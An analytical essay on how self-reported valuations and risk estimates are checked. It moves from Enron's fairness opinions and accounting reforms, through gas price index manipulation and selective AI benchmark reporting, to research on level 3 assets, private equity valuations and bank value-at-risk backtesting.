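In the Rhythms hedge of June 1999, Enron gave its chief financial officer's partnership, LJM1, Enron shares with a market value of $276m. Because LJM1 could not freely sell the shares, Enron discounted them by $108m, to $168m. In return, Enron received $64m of notes and an option it valued at $104m, so each side appeared to give $168m. PwC valued the option at $100m to $140m and charged $800,000 for its opinion that the values were fair.

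LJM1 had received the shares at a discount because their sale was restricted, but when Enron ended the deal in March 2000, LJM1 returned shares valued without that discount. Gwilliam and Jackson report that apparently nobody gave a fairness opinion on this second exchange.

A second court-appointed examiner, Harrison Goldin, investigated PwC's work. The court needed him because Batson's law firm had clients among the companies under investigation, as CFO reported. In November 2003 Goldin concluded that a court could find PwC's two fairness opinions, on the Rhythms hedge and on the first Raptor, to be malpractice and "grossly negligent". PwC had earned $1.8m for the pair. Gwilliam and Jackson list his reasons, which include these:

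- PwC delivered its opinion after the deal had closed, and Enron's board never received it.
- PwC was advising LJM1 on tax and other aspects of the same transactions, yet it told Enron that it had no conflict of interest.
- PwC knew that Enron had agreed not to hedge its Rhythms shares, and did not look into the matter.
- PwC relied on statements from Enron's managers that it knew to be unreasonable or unjustified.
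- The teams had little experience of fairness opinions and lacked experience in valuing key parts of the deals.

PwC replied that the criticisms were "without merit". It said that Enron had hired it only for valuation work "based on unaudited assumptions provided by Enron management", and that the board had approved the deals either before that work or without knowing of it. The claim about the board seems weak for the Rhythms hedge, because the directors approved that hedge on the understanding that Enron would receive PwC's opinion.

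PwC's first point is more defensible, because a valuer can agree to calculate from a client's assumptions and do the arithmetic correctly. But such an opinion adds little support to the result, since it gives no reason to trust the assumptions, and anyone who already trusted them could have repeated the calculation. Directors who saw a large accounting firm's name on a valuation would probably have assumed that the firm had tested more than the arithmetic.

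KPMG Consulting's valuation of the Eli Lilly deal mishandled risk. The appraisers estimated the energy savings with a Monte Carlo simulation, which generates many random scenarios. In the bankruptcy examiner's view, they then applied a discount rate suited to a bond, and so accepted that the simulation had removed every risk except that of the customer failing to pay. But a simulation only describes the uncertainty about savings over 15 years and does not reduce it.

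Goldin found evidence of negligence by KPMG, which audited the LJM partnerships, and thought a court could conclude that the firm had been "willfully blind" to fraud in Fastow's deals, according to press reports collected by the publication CFO.

Chase Securities, an investment bank, did more than accept Enron's assumptions. According to internal emails, it helped Enron define "fair market value" in a group of forestry deals so that it "always turns out to be equal to the value" at which a special purpose entity had bought the business. Comparing the price with this value could then never reveal that the price was wrong. Accountants often treat a price as evidence of value because a real buyer wants to pay less and a real seller wants to receive more. An entity that Enron had set up, and whose losses Enron would normally bear, had no such reason to haggle.

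Andersen also required a legal opinion on the transfer before it would accept some of Enron's asset sales. Vinson & Elkins, Enron's main outside law firm, wrote several of these opinions. Batson found evidence that the firm knew the opinions did not address the critical issues under the accounting rule, and knew that Andersen was using them to support Enron's accounts. The auditors relied on the lawyers, PwC relied on Enron's managers, and the directors said they had relied on management and the professionals. A deal could therefore carry many signatures even if few people had independently examined its value.

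Evidence is mixed on whether outside appraisal makes valuations more reliable. Gwilliam and Jackson cite a 2000 study by Dietrich, Harris and Muller, which found that property valuations were more reliable when an external appraiser made them and a large international firm audited them. But Barth and Clinch, in a 1998 study of Australian companies, found no difference in reliability between internal and external appraisals. Even the favourable result may not apply to Enron's deals, because a property appraiser can usually compare a building with others sold recently, while Andersen had no comparable sales for a film service that did not exist.

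### What the accounts told their readers

Enron disclosed more in its notes than critics sometimes suggest. It identified the activities that used mark-to-market accounting, gave the total assets and liabilities involved, and said that the values of merchant investments came from market prices, "independent appraisals and cash flow analyses". But it listed these sources together, so readers couldn't tell from the notes which of them had produced the year's gains.

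Some outsiders nevertheless saw problems in Enron's accounts. By 1998 at least one large institutional investor was keeping the company out of its actively managed portfolio because of the extent of its off-balance-sheet entities and the complexity of its filings. In September 2000, a month after Enron's shares reached their high of $90, Jonathan Weil of the *Wall Street Journal* pointed out that the company would have lost money in that year's second quarter without its unrealised, non-cash gains.

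The JP Morgan analyst who wrote about the Sutton Bridge power plant in June 1999 had also seen the general pattern, writing that an Enron subsidiary had "significant flexibility in structuring contracts and hence booking earnings". The analyst noted that profit arrived long before cash, and that the shares looked cheaper than they were when investors compared their price with a year's earnings, because those earnings included profit from later years. The analyst discussed this calmly, under the heading "Financial Engineering Accelerates Earnings", as something to allow for when valuing the shares.

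These cases support Gwilliam and Jackson's doubt that fuller disclosure would have exposed Enron much sooner, and add two reasons for it. Enron's worst failures included investments it did not write down, and an omitted loss is harder to see in a table of gains and losses than an inflated gain. Fuller notes on its huge volume of routine trading might also have hidden the few valuations that mattered most. Still, the doubt has limits, because although Weil could show that one quarter's profit depended on unrealised gains, nobody outside Enron could have separated gains based on quoted prices from those based on the company's own forecasts.

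In 1992 the SEC's staff accepted Enron's accounting on the basis of assurances about objective data, but they had no procedure for checking whether Enron kept its word. They left the testing of the models to Andersen and apparently never asked whether it had done any, though the SEC had the power to ask. After finishing a review of Enron's 1997 annual report in February 1999, the SEC did not plan another until 2002.

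"The watchdogs were asleep at the gate," said Senator Joe Lieberman in the Senate Governmental Affairs Committee's *Report Reveals “Systemic and Catastrophic Failure” of Financial Oversight in Enron Case*. That is a reasonable description of the SEC, but Andersen was paying attention and was worried, and it signed the accounts anyway.

### New rules for modelled values

In October 2002 the Emerging Issues Task Force, a committee that settles narrow questions of American accounting, withdrew the 1998 guidance that had required companies to mark energy trading contracts to market. Under the new decision, known as EITF 02-3, a company could generally mark such a contract to market only if it was a derivative, which excluded many agreements for storage or pipeline capacity.

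EITF 02-3 also barred companies from booking a gain on signing a derivative held for trading unless quoted prices, comparable transactions or other observable data supported the contract's value. The firm with the 20-year contract and only five years of quoted prices could not have booked its $98.2m day-one profit. The rule would not have blocked Enron's first Blockbuster gain, which came from a supposed sale.

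SFAS 157, the 2006 standard that introduced the three fair value levels in the United States, removed that restriction on day-one profit. Companies instead had to judge whether the price paid was the fair value. The restriction, which was the strictest American rule against profits from a company's own model, had lasted about five years.

In exchange, SFAS 157 requires companies to give readers more information about level 3 values. A company must explain the change between the opening and closing balance by showing purchases and sales, transfers in and out of the level, and gains and losses. It must also state how much of its profit consists of unrealised gains on level 3 items it still holds. This addresses the gap in Enron's notes, because readers can subtract those gains to see what profit is left. Gwilliam and Jackson think it debatable how far Enron directly influenced the standard.

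A 2011 amendment required companies to disclose figures for their main unobservable inputs. A company might disclose that it discounts a class of contracts at rates from 8% to 12%. Readers can see that range, but they still can't tell which rate is right for which contract.

### The Sarbanes–Oxley Act

Congress passed the Sarbanes–Oxley Act in July 2002, after an even larger accounting scandal at the telephone company WorldCom. The Congressional Research Service (2003) thought the Act made perhaps the most far-reaching changes to American securities law since the 1930s. Most of the Act concerns the people who prepare and check accounts, and little of it covers how to value anything.

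| What the Act requires | The weakness at Enron |
|---|---|
| The chief executive and chief financial officer certify each annual and quarterly report, and face up to 20 years in prison for a wilfully false certificate. | Enron's leaders could say that they had relied on their subordinates. |
| Managers report on the company's internal controls every year, and at larger companies the auditor gives an opinion on them. | The board set controls on dealings with Fastow's partnerships, but the controls did not work. |
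| An auditor may not sell an audit client appraisals, fairness opinions, bookkeeping or various other services. | Andersen valued the Blockbuster contract and helped to design deals that it then audited. |
| Independent directors hire and oversee the auditor. Members of the audit team wait a year before taking a top finance post at the client. | Enron's managers overruled Andersen on disclosure, and dozens of its accountants joined the company. |
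| Employees who report suspected fraud have legal protection, and the audit committee keeps a channel for complaints. | Sherron Watkins's warning reached the chairman in August 2001, but outside directors did not see her letter until Enron had begun to collapse. |
| A new body, the Public Company Accounting Oversight Board (PCAOB), sets audit standards, inspects audit firms and punishes them. | Accountants largely set their own audit standards and disciplined one another. |

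The Act also required the SEC to review every listed company's filings at least once every three years. The SEC already had that goal before Enron failed, and it would have led to a review of Enron's filings in 2002, as the SEC had planned.

The ban on consulting would have stopped Andersen from appraising a contract for an audit client, but it would not have affected the work of PwC, KPMG Consulting and Chase, because they did not audit Enron. PwC was already subject to rules on conflicts, and Goldin thought the firm had broken both its own guidelines and its industry's standards.

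### Did the reforms work?

In *SOX after Ten Years* (2014), the broadest survey of the evidence, Coates and Srinivasan reviewed more than 120 papers. They found that financial reporting seemed to have improved since the Act, but that the research connecting the improvement to the Act was weak. The direct costs were substantial and fell disproportionately on smaller companies, though they declined over time. Coates and Srinivasan considered the research inconclusive on whether the Act had done more good than harm overall.

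One reason is that the Act applied to nearly every listed company at once, leaving few others for comparison. In *The Effect of SOX Section 404* (2010), Iliev avoided this problem when studying the internal-control reports. Companies with less than $75m in publicly held shares could delay the reports, so Iliev compared companies just above that threshold with similar ones just below it. Those that had to comply reported more conservative earnings, which is what the rule's supporters wanted. But complying also reduced the market value of small companies. The design is unusually strong, but it provides little evidence about companies as large as Enron.

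Cohen, Dey and Lys, in *Real and Accrual-Based Earnings Management in the Pre- and Post-Sarbanes-Oxley Periods* (2008), studied two ways managers reach profit targets. Managers can adjust accruals, the part of profit that has not yet arrived as cash and often depends on estimates, or they can change the business itself, for instance by cutting research or offering discounts to bring sales forward. The study found that manipulation through accruals rose until 2002 and then fell, while manipulation through real decisions increased. Managers seem to have moved some of their effort to a method that auditors can't easily challenge. But the study compares the periods before and after the Sarbanes-Oxley Act, and the shock of the scandals may have changed behaviour as much as the law did.

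The Act's protection for whistleblowers helped few employees at first. Moberly's *Unfulfilled Expectations* (2007) examined the Act's first three years and found that only 3.6% of employees who complained of retaliation won at the first administrative stage, and 6.5% on appeal. Some of the complaints may have been weak, but such low success rates were unlikely to encourage other employees to speak up.

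The most direct evidence about audits comes from the PCAOB, whose inspectors found in 2023 that firms had issued their opinions without enough evidence in 46% of the audits examined. In 2024 the share fell to 39% overall and to 20% at the four largest firms. An auditor can fail to gather enough evidence for a number that is correct, so these figures do not show how many companies' accounts were wrong. Inspectors also choose many audits because they look risky, so the rate for all audits is probably lower.

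Accounting estimates remain especially hard to audit. The International Forum of Independent Audit Regulators surveys inspection results from many countries. In 2023, about a third of the inspected audits of listed companies had at least one finding, and estimates were among the most common areas of failure.

Griffith, Hammersley and Kadous suggest a reason in *Audits of Complex Estimates as Verification of Management Numbers* (2015), based on interviews with 24 experienced auditors. The auditors mostly started from management's model and checked its parts one at a time. They seldom built their own estimate or asked whether management's was reasonable as a whole. PwC described its work for Enron similarly, but these auditors had no obvious conflict of interest and were doing what they understood an audit to require.

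Audit firms can also cheat on inspections. KPMG hired former PCAOB employees, and some of its senior staff used leaked lists of planned inspections to revise their work on the selected audits. In 2019 the firm agreed to pay a $50m penalty over this and over cheating in internal training exams. An inspection measures a firm's ordinary practice only if the firm does not know which audits inspectors will choose.

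### Who chooses the assumptions, and who pays

Sarbanes–Oxley moved the power to hire the auditor from managers to independent directors, but the audited company still pays the fee. In 1933, several senators had proposed that government auditors inspect public companies. Accountants and others argued that the market was too large and complex for that, and private firms kept the work.

The Act did change who pays for the auditors' overseer, the PCAOB. Listed companies and brokers fund it through a levy, so no company can punish it by taking its business elsewhere. Brundage and colleagues recommend a similar "auditor of auditors" for AI. They also recommend an urgent search for ways to pay auditors that make them less dependent on the companies they examine.

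Even if someone else paid the auditor, the company would still choose the assumptions behind the first estimate under every rule described here, and it usually knows more about the asset than its auditor does. American audit standards let an auditor test the company's method, develop a separate estimate, or compare the figure with events after the end of the year. Comparison with later events is the most convincing test, but for a forecast of years six to twenty the events come far too late. A separate estimate replaces one set of unobservable inputs with another. An auditor who prefers a higher discount rate can insist on a wider range or refuse to sign, but can seldom prove the company wrong without a market price.

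## Do published prices and public benchmarks keep estimates honest?

An auditor who disputes a firm's model has a much stronger case if someone outside the firm publishes a price. But an outside figure is only as independent as the people who supply it. In the American gas market around 2000, traders supplied the figures behind the published prices, and many held contracts whose value depended on those prices.

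### How traders helped set the price of gas

Gas prices vary by location, and most deals were private, so buyers and sellers relied on trade publications for the going price. The two most widely used were *Gas Daily*, which published daily prices for more than 100 locations, and *Inside FERC*, which published monthly ones. *Inside FERC* was a private newsletter, not a publication of the Federal Energy Regulatory Commission (FERC), which regulates interstate trade in gas and electricity.

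FERC's *Price Manipulation in Western Markets* (2003), a staff report on the energy crisis of 2000 and 2001, describes how trade publications compiled their gas price indexes. Reporters for *Gas Daily* asked traders, mostly by phone or fax, for the prices and volumes of their deals. *Inside FERC* had traders fill in a spreadsheet of their fixed-price deals for the next month's gas. Editors looked for prices more than two standard deviations from the mean and checked some deals with the other party before calculating an index. Reporting was voluntary, and few companies supervised the traders who did it.

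Many contracts then used the index as their price. In a swap, the buyer pays a fixed price and receives the index price. In February 2001 Reliant, a Houston energy company, bought a swap on 10,000 MMBtu (million British thermal units) of gas a day at $17.50 per MMBtu. Reliant made $170,250 on the first day, when the index for southern California was $34.53, and a total of $702,550 over 15 days. A trader with such a swap makes more money as the index rises, and might also be reporting prices to the publication that calculates it.

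Suppose that only four real deals take place at some location, each for 10,000 MMBtu, at $4.90, $4.95, $5.05 and $5.10. Their average is $5.00. A trader holds a swap on 100,000 MMBtu a day for a 30-day month at a fixed price of $5.00, and so would break even. The trader now reports three deals that never happened, each for 20,000 MMBtu at $5.10:

index = (40,000 × $5.00 + 60,000 × $5.10) ÷ 100,000 = $5.06

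The swap covers 3 million MMBtu, so the extra six cents are worth $180,000. The editors' outlier test removes nothing, because the false price matches a real one. The report closest to failing the test is the genuine one at $4.90. If there had been a hundred times as many real deals, the trader would have made only about $4,400 from the same three false reports.

### What the traders reported

By early 2003 five large energy companies had admitted that employees gave the publications false data: Dynegy, American Electric Power (AEP), Williams, CMS and El Paso. Some traders invented deals, inflated volumes or left out deals that hurt their position. One Dynegy trader recalled that a boss said "this is how the game is played" and expected the trader to join in.

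El Paso's traders reported high prices when the company stood to gain from a rise and low prices when it stood to gain from a fall, a practice they called "book bias". Three of its trading desks reported 2,262 deals between July 2000 and December 2001, but only 16 matched a real El Paso deal in both price and volume. About 80% of the reports gave a price within the market's range, so an editor would have struggled to spot the false ones. At the company's western desk, by contrast, about 80% of reports matched a real deal exactly.

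Editors suspected some of this. A *Gas Daily* reporter told a Williams trader that Williams's figures had moved the index at one location by up to 10 cents because so few others had reported there. The trader refused to name the other parties to the deals, citing confidentiality. In another case, a Williams trader falsely named other parties, who denied the deals when an editor asked them.

Many traders said they were only correcting for other people's lies. A trader can invent deals and still report roughly the right price. Reliant's staff agreed on a range for the market, took its midpoint, and wrote up fictitious deals that averaged to that midpoint. About 65% of the midpoints they reported were within 1% of the midpoint of Reliant's real deals, and about 97% were within 5%. But errors of this size matter to someone with a large enough position. In the example above, an error of 1.2% was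 worth $180,000.

FERC's staff called it "preposterous" that traders could guess the size of everyone else's distortions and exactly offset them. In the staff's data, six large gas buyers in California paid on average $0.30 per MMBtu less than the index for their fixed-price purchases between October 2000 and June 2001. Since the index was supposed to reflect fixed-price deals, the gap suggests that false reports had pushed it up, although skilled buying could explain part of the difference. The staff still blamed the energy crisis mainly on short supply and badly designed market rules.

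### Penalties and repairs

The Commodity Futures Trading Commission (CFTC), which regulates American futures markets, brought most of the cases over false reporting. A 2007 report by GAO, the audit agency of the US Congress, lists the CFTC's penalties up to September 2006. The penalties in 20 settled cases against companies that involved false reporting total about $269m. AEP and Coral Energy each paid $30m, Duke Energy's trading unit $28m, and El Paso and Williams $20m each. AEP's trading unit also agreed to pay a $30m criminal penalty to avoid prosecution.

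Some companies had investigated themselves and found nothing wrong. Coral interviewed the employees who dealt with the publications and told FERC that its information had "accurately reflected then current market information". Mirant, the largest gas marketer of 2001, also cleared its traders. Coral received a $30m penalty in 2004, and Mirant paid $12.5m. The CFTC (2007) alleged that five Coral traders had regularly circulated an email with directions to report prices that would benefit their positions. The traders later settled the complaint for $1m.

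Investigators could test such denials because every real deal left a record. El Paso, for example, compiled its reported and actual trades side by side, and the CFTC credited it for this in *El Paso Trading Unit Agrees to Pay $20 Million* (2003). FERC's staff wanted to make such checks routine. Its executive summary recommends that an index use only data that a public agency can audit, that companies keep their records for three years, and that a company's risk management office submit the figures instead of its traders, with a certificate from the chief risk officer. In July 2003 FERC called for voluntary reporting standards, with protection for companies that made honest mistakes, according to Oil & Gas Journal's *CFTC settles natural gas fixing charges against Williams, EnCana* (2003).

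### Real trades that misled

Checking reports against records exposes invented deals, but real deals also distorted prices. In December 2000 Reliant repeatedly bought and resold far more gas at the California border than it needed, sometimes making a deal every 10 seconds. FERC's staff estimated that this raised the market price that month by an average of $8.54 per MMBtu. Enron also traded physical gas to move a price. It shifted the price by only about 10 cents, but earned more than $3m because it held a much larger position in financial contracts.

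Other companies made trades to look bigger. In a round-trip trade, two companies agree to sell each other the same amount of energy at the same time and price. Neither gains or loses, but both can report more sales. Reliant did this solely to climb the trade press's rankings of energy traders, according to the SEC's *In the Matter of Eddie Richard Meche* (2005), and paid one partner $50,000 for its help. The trades inflated the revenue of its subsidiary Reliant Resources by 17.7% in 1999, 5.3% in 2000 and 10.6% in 2001. When the subsidiary sold shares to the public in 2001, it called itself the country's fifth-largest power marketer in its prospectus.

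The SEC (2004) found that CMS, Reliant's main partner, had overstated its revenue by $5.2bn over five quarters. CMS had also overstated its trading volume by 78% in late 2000 and by 72% in the first nine months of 2001, and the inflated volume put it near the top of the rankings. Dynegy made two very large round-trip trades on one day in November 2001 and included them in press releases about its growth. The SEC (2002) settled with Dynegy for a $3m penalty over these trades and a $300m loan that Dynegy had presented as operating cash flow. Like Enron's prepays, the loan narrowed a gap between reported profit and cash that marking to market had created.

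In July 1999, accounting staff at Reliant noticed that the first round-trip trades seemed to have no business purpose. They asked the chief risk control officer, Eddie Meche, who said such trades were standard in the industry and told them to book the deals. Meche later settled with the SEC without admitting or denying its findings. FERC's staff wanted chief risk officers to certify price reports because those officers have no stake in the index. The plan depends on them objecting to misleading figures, but Meche allowed such figures at Reliant.

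### Chatbot Arena and Llama 4

AI developers also compete for places in public rankings. By early 2025 the most influential was Chatbot Arena, a website launched in 2023. A visitor types a question, reads answers from two unnamed models, and votes for the better one. The site converts the votes into scores with the Bradley–Terry model, a statistical method that accounts for each opponent's strength. A model that leads another by 100 points should win about 64% of their contests.

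Developers choose neither the Arena's questions nor its judges, which should make it a good outside check. But *The Leaderboard Illusion* (Singh, Nan and colleagues, 2025) found that the Arena let a few developers test several unreleased versions of a model in private and publish only the best score. The researchers counted 27 private versions from Meta in the run-up to the release of Llama 4, and 10 from Google between January and March 2025. Many of them work at Cohere, which competes on the same leaderboard, and they began the study after noticing that the site showed Cohere's model less often than its rivals.

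To see how much a developer could gain by publishing only its better score, researchers entered two identical copies of one Cohere model on a public leaderboard. One scored 1,069 and the other 1,052, with four other models ranked between them. The margins of error were about 20 points either way, so the difference could easily have been due to chance. A developer that withheld the lower score would still have gained four places without improving its model.

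The gain from luck grows with the number of entries. If each score equals a model's true strength plus a random error with standard deviation σ, the highest of N scores for identical models will on average exceed the true strength by:

- 0.56σ when N = 2
- 1.54σ when N = 10
- 2.0σ when N = 27

If the margins of error are 95% intervals, σ is about 11 points, so the best of 27 identical models would gain about 22 points from luck alone. Singh and colleagues report larger gains in simulations where the versions differ in quality, but their figures are inconsistent. They give about 100 points for 10 versions in one place and about 50 points for 20 in another.

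Developers normally choose the best of several versions of a model, and Singh and colleagues accept that private testing has legitimate uses. Apart from the effect of luck, a score chosen this way is fair if the public gets the version that received it. In April 2025, however, Meta promoted a high Arena score for Llama 4 Maverick that came from an experimental version tuned for conversation, and released a different version. The released version ranked far lower when the Arena tested it.

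Frequent testing also gives a developer more visitors' questions to use for training. Singh and colleagues estimate that Google and OpenAI each received about a fifth of all Arena data. When they trained a model on a mixture containing 70% Arena data, its win rate on a test resembling the Arena rose from 23.5% to 49.9%, but it improved little on other tasks. *Peeking Behind Closed Doors* (2025) also warns that some models may have become overfitted to the formats and subjects popular on the site.

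Singh and colleagues recommended that the Arena publish every score permanently, including those of private versions, and limit each developer to perhaps three private versions at a time. Publishing every score would let readers see how many versions a developer tested to get its best score.

### Leaked questions and in-house scores

The questions in a fixed, published test can also end up in a model's training data, a problem known as contamination. Suppose a model can answer 60% of a 100-question test unaided, but its training data included the answers to 20 questions. If it reproduces all 20 answers and gets 60% of the other 80 questions right, it will score 68%. Anyone who reruns the test will also get 68%, which confirms that the developer reported the score correctly but can't show that the score overstates what the model can do.

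Keeping the questions secret prevents this but also prevents outsiders from repeating the test. An independent organisation can hold the questions and run the test, but the public must then trust it.

Similar doubts apply when a developer calculates its own version of a public index. Anthropic's in-house version of the Epoch Capabilities Index draws partly on internal benchmarks, so its scores may differ from those on Epoch AI's public scale. A constant gap would be harmless, but one that widened with each new model would be harder to dismiss, especially as Anthropic also uses its index to judge the pace of its research. The company might be tuning its models to its internal tests, perhaps without meaning to, or those tests might measure real progress that the public ones miss. Outsiders can measure the gap for released models, but they can't tell which explanation is right without access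 to the internal tests.

### What the two kinds of check can reach

Trading records and reruns catch the same sorts of distortion and miss the same sorts.

| Distortion | In energy trading | In AI benchmarks | Does checking the records or rerunning the test expose it? |
|---|---|---|---|
| The reported result does not belong to the real thing | El Paso's invented deals | The Arena score of a Llama 4 version that Meta did not release | Yes |
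| The reporter leaves out unwelcome results | Traders who reported only the deals that suited them | The best score from many private versions | Partly: full records show the missing deals, and fresh votes remove the luck |
| The result is real but misleading | Round-trip trades | A high score on leaked questions | No |

An imperfect reference number can still restrain the people who report. Most of El Paso's invented prices stayed within the market's range, because a wilder figure would have attracted questions. Similarly, a developer that reported weak hacking skills for a model that led the public coding tests would have to explain the discrepancy. This helps only where a public test measures something close to the danger in question. It also leaves a good deal of room for error, as gas traders showed by making money while staying inside the range.

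Both remedies also depend on access to records. In October 2002, FERC's staff could require the ten largest gas marketers to compare what they had reported with what they had traded. The other party to each real deal also had its own record of the price. By contrast, a confidential test on an unreleased model may leave no record except the developer's.

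## Was Enron exceptional among firms that value their own assets and risks?

Enron's collapse shows how far one company went with its own estimates, but not how often other companies do something similar. Gwilliam and Jackson argue that Enron's valuation problems were generic, but their evidence is a case study of a company that was investigated only because it failed. Firms whose estimates turn out well don't get that kind of investigation. To learn whether self-reported numbers usually err in one direction, researchers need to check the numbers of many firms against other evidence. They have used share prices, later sales, later losses, and other firms' estimates of the same thing.

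### What investors pay for a level 3 dollar

American banks began to disclose in 2008 how much of their assets and liabilities fell into each fair value level. Song, Thomas and Yi (2010), in *FAS 157 and the Impact of Corporate Governance Mechanisms*, used the first three quarters of that year to estimate how much value investors placed on each dollar of reported assets. If investors take the reported figure at face value, the answer should be about one dollar. For levels 1 and 2 it was close to that, and for level 3 it was lower. The gap depended heavily on how well the bank was governed:

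| Value investors placed on $1 of reported assets | Level 1 | Level 2 | Level 3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Banks with weak governance | $0.81 | $0.83 | $0.06 |
| Banks with strong governance | $1.01 | $0.97 | $0.82 |

The six cents is statistically indistinguishable from zero. Investors suspected that level 3 liabilities were understated, and counted each reported dollar of them as more than a dollar owed.

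These figures measure what investors believed, which may differ from what the assets were worth. In 2008 trading in many mortgage securities had largely stopped, and investors might have marked down any hard-to-sell asset even if they thought the bank's estimate was honest. Well-governed banks may also have owned better assets. The study is therefore good evidence that investors distrusted level 3 values, but much weaker evidence that banks had inflated them.

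It is also evidence that the values were informative. During a financial crisis, investors in well-governed banks still valued each reported dollar that they could not check at 82 cents. A University of Hawaii dissertation, *The value relevance of the fair value hierarchy of FAS 157*, found that the three levels gave investors information in every industry sector it covered, though to varying degrees.

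Later research suggests that investors are less discriminating. In *Market pricing of banks' fair value assets reported under SFAS 157*, Goh, Li and colleagues (2015) found that investors did not price level 3 assets differently depending on the gains banks had reported on them. The gains may have been sound, or investors may have been unable to tell good gains from bad ones. More explanation may help. In *Fair Value Disclosures Beyond SFAS 157*, Goh found less uncertainty about level 3 assets at firms that disclosed more than the standard required. But firms choose whether to disclose more, and those with sound values have more reason to do so, so the extra disclosure may not be what reduced the uncertainty.

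### Fund managers who need new money

A private equity fund buys companies, or stakes in them, and sells them some years later. Until then, its manager estimates what each holding is worth and reports the total to investors as the fund's net asset value. A fund typically lasts ten years, but the manager usually raises the next one after three to six years, when much of the portfolio is still unsold. In January 2013 an SEC enforcement chief, Bruce Karpati, said the agency had seen managers write up assets while they were raising money and write them down soon afterwards.

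Barber and Yasuda (2015), in *Interim Fund Performance and Fundraising in Private Equity*, tested how common this was with data on more than 800 US-focused funds raised between 1993 and 2009. Managers had a strong motive, because those whose buyout fund ranked in the top quarter of its age group raised a successor at 5.7 times the rate of those in the bottom quarter. Rankings tended to peak around fundraising and slip afterwards.

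An honest manager could produce the same peak by selling a successful company at a good price and then approaching investors. Barber and Yasuda therefore separated funds that had recently sold a lot from funds that had sold little. The peaks were clearest among funds that had sold a lot, which suggests good timing. Among funds that had sold little, a peak appeared only if the manager was small, young or had a modest record, and these funds also made larger and more frequent write-downs after the manager had raised the money. An investor who bought a buyout fund at its reported value during fundraising and held it to the end would have done reliably worse than one who bought at other times. The difference for venture capital funds was in the same direction but could have been due to chance.

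Brown, Gredil and Kaplan (2018), in *Do Private Equity Funds Manipulate Reported Returns?*, doubt that tests of this kind are reliable. Reported values lag behind markets, so their errors depend on past market returns and the fund's past cash flows. Many of the variables researchers use to explain these errors depend on the same things, so a test can find a pattern unrelated to manipulation. Brown and colleagues designed their own measures to avoid this problem and applied them to 2,071 funds, using records from over 200 institutional investors.

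Brown and colleagues found that managers who failed to raise another fund had often reported good performance that later reversed. Managers who valued their assets aggressively were less likely to raise new money, even after allowing for performance. Successful managers' reported performance did not reverse on average, and the best seem to have reported cautiously, perhaps to protect their reputations against later bad luck. The researchers conclude that investors see through much of the inflation, but only through costly research into each manager. That is plausible, although desperate managers may also put investors off in other ways, and the valuations could be a symptom of the desperation that investors noticed.

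The most direct challenge to the claim that private equity managers inflate their valuations is Niklas Huether's *Do Private Equity Managers Raise Funds on (Sur)real Returns?* (CLS Blue Sky Blog, 2019). Huether examined valuations of 2,451 individual holdings in 121 buyout funds and found no sign that managers had inflated them. Managers with weak reputations were slow to invest at first, then hurried to spend their money before asking investors for more, and overpaid by about 35%.

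Suppose a fund bought a company for $100m some years ago, and the company is now worth $200m. Just before fundraising, the fund pays $100m for a second company that is worth $74m, and reports it at cost, as funds commonly do with a recent purchase. The fund's reported value is $300m. A year later it writes the second company down to $74m, and the total falls to $274m. Anyone who saw only the totals would suspect that the manager had inflated the portfolio's value.

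Huether's explanation accounts for the peaks without any false valuation, and it rests on more detailed data than the other two studies had, though it covers fewer funds. It is only partly reassuring for investors, because a company bought for 35% too much and carried at cost is still overvalued in the report they read. The error favours the manager, even though the manager has followed an ordinary convention.

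### Backtesting a bank's estimate of its own risk

Banks also report how much they might lose, and these reports are the closest precedent for an AI developer's risk report. The bank knows the most about the risk, it builds the model, and a higher estimate costs it money.

For their trading, large banks calculate **value at risk** (VaR). A one-day VaR of $50m at the 99% level means that the bank expects to lose more than $50m on only one trading day in 100. Regulators use the figure to set the bank's capital, the funding from shareholders that absorbs losses. They scale it up to ten days, normally by multiplying by √10, and then multiply an average of recent values by a factor k, which starts at 3:

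capital = 3 × √10 × $50m = $474m

A bank that reports $40m instead of $50m needs only $379m, which is $95m less. The reported figure depends on choices such as how many years of past prices to use and how volatile to assume markets will be. An outsider would struggle to show that any one of these choices was wrong.

**Backtesting** gets around this by ignoring the model and counting its failures. Over 250 trading days, about a year, losses should exceed a correct 99% VaR about 2.5 times. Regulators call each such day an exception and sort banks into three zones:

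- **Green**, for up to four exceptions. The factor k stays at 3.
- **Yellow**, for five to nine. The factor rises with each exception, and the bank has to show that its model is sound.
- **Red**, for ten or more. The factor is 4, and in extreme cases the regulator can stop the bank from using its model.

If daily results were independent and normally distributed, the bank that reported $40m would expect about eight exceptions a year instead of 2.5, and would have about a 10% chance of staying in the green zone. An honest bank would have about the same chance of landing in the yellow zone through bad luck. So the test can catch a fairly modest understatement. Nobody could say the same of the checks on Enron's contracts, and no ready equivalent exists for estimates of AI catastrophe.

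The penalty comes late, because the bank holds less capital today while the exceptions accumulate over the following months. The penalty is also not severe. If k rose to 3.75, the bank reporting $40m would have to hold $474m, the same amount an honest bank holds without any penalty. A bank that finds it hard to raise money now but expects it to be easier next year may find underreporting attractive.

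### More exceptions when capital was short

Begley, Purnanandam and Zheng (2017), in *The Strategic Under-Reporting of Bank Risk*, tested whether banks make that trade. They collected 497 quarterly observations of VaR figures and exceptions from 16 large commercial banks in the United States, Canada and Europe from 2002 to 2013. A correct model should average 0.63 exceptions a quarter, and the banks averaged 0.54.

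That seemingly reassuring average combines very different periods. From 2002 to 2006 there were only 0.09 exceptions a quarter, a seventh of the expected number, so the banks were if anything overstating their risk. There were 1.52 a quarter in the crisis years of 2007 to 2009, and 0.15 from 2010 to 2013.

Begley and colleagues mainly compare quarters in which a bank had more capital with quarters in which the same bank had less. When a bank's equity fell by one standard deviation, it had on average 1.17 more exceptions in the next quarter, after allowing for conditions that affected all banks at the time. Under simplifying assumptions, they estimate that such a bank understated its VaR by about 20%.

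One strength of the design is that risk-taking alone can't explain extra exceptions. A bank that responds to trouble by gambling should report a higher VaR, and its losses should still exceed that figure only one day in 100. If they exceed it more often, that points to a fault in the report.

But the banks may have made an honest mistake. Some were less prepared than others for the financial crisis because their models were based on data from calm markets. The crisis then caused many exceptions at these banks and wiped out much of their capital. To rule this out, Begley and colleagues compared banks on either side of the boundary between green and yellow. A bank already heading for the yellow zone has less to lose from further exceptions, but its model should be about as good as that of a bank just inside the green zone. Banks on the yellow side averaged 2.38 exceptions in the next quarter,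 compared with 0.28 on the green side.

That is a large difference, but only 24 observations lie on the yellow side, against 392 on the green. With so few cases, it is hard to tell a sudden jump at the boundary from a steep slope. A bank with a poor model would also be expected to have past exceptions. The link between low capital and exceptions seems solid. Some banks probably also understated their risk on purpose, but the evidence for that is weaker.

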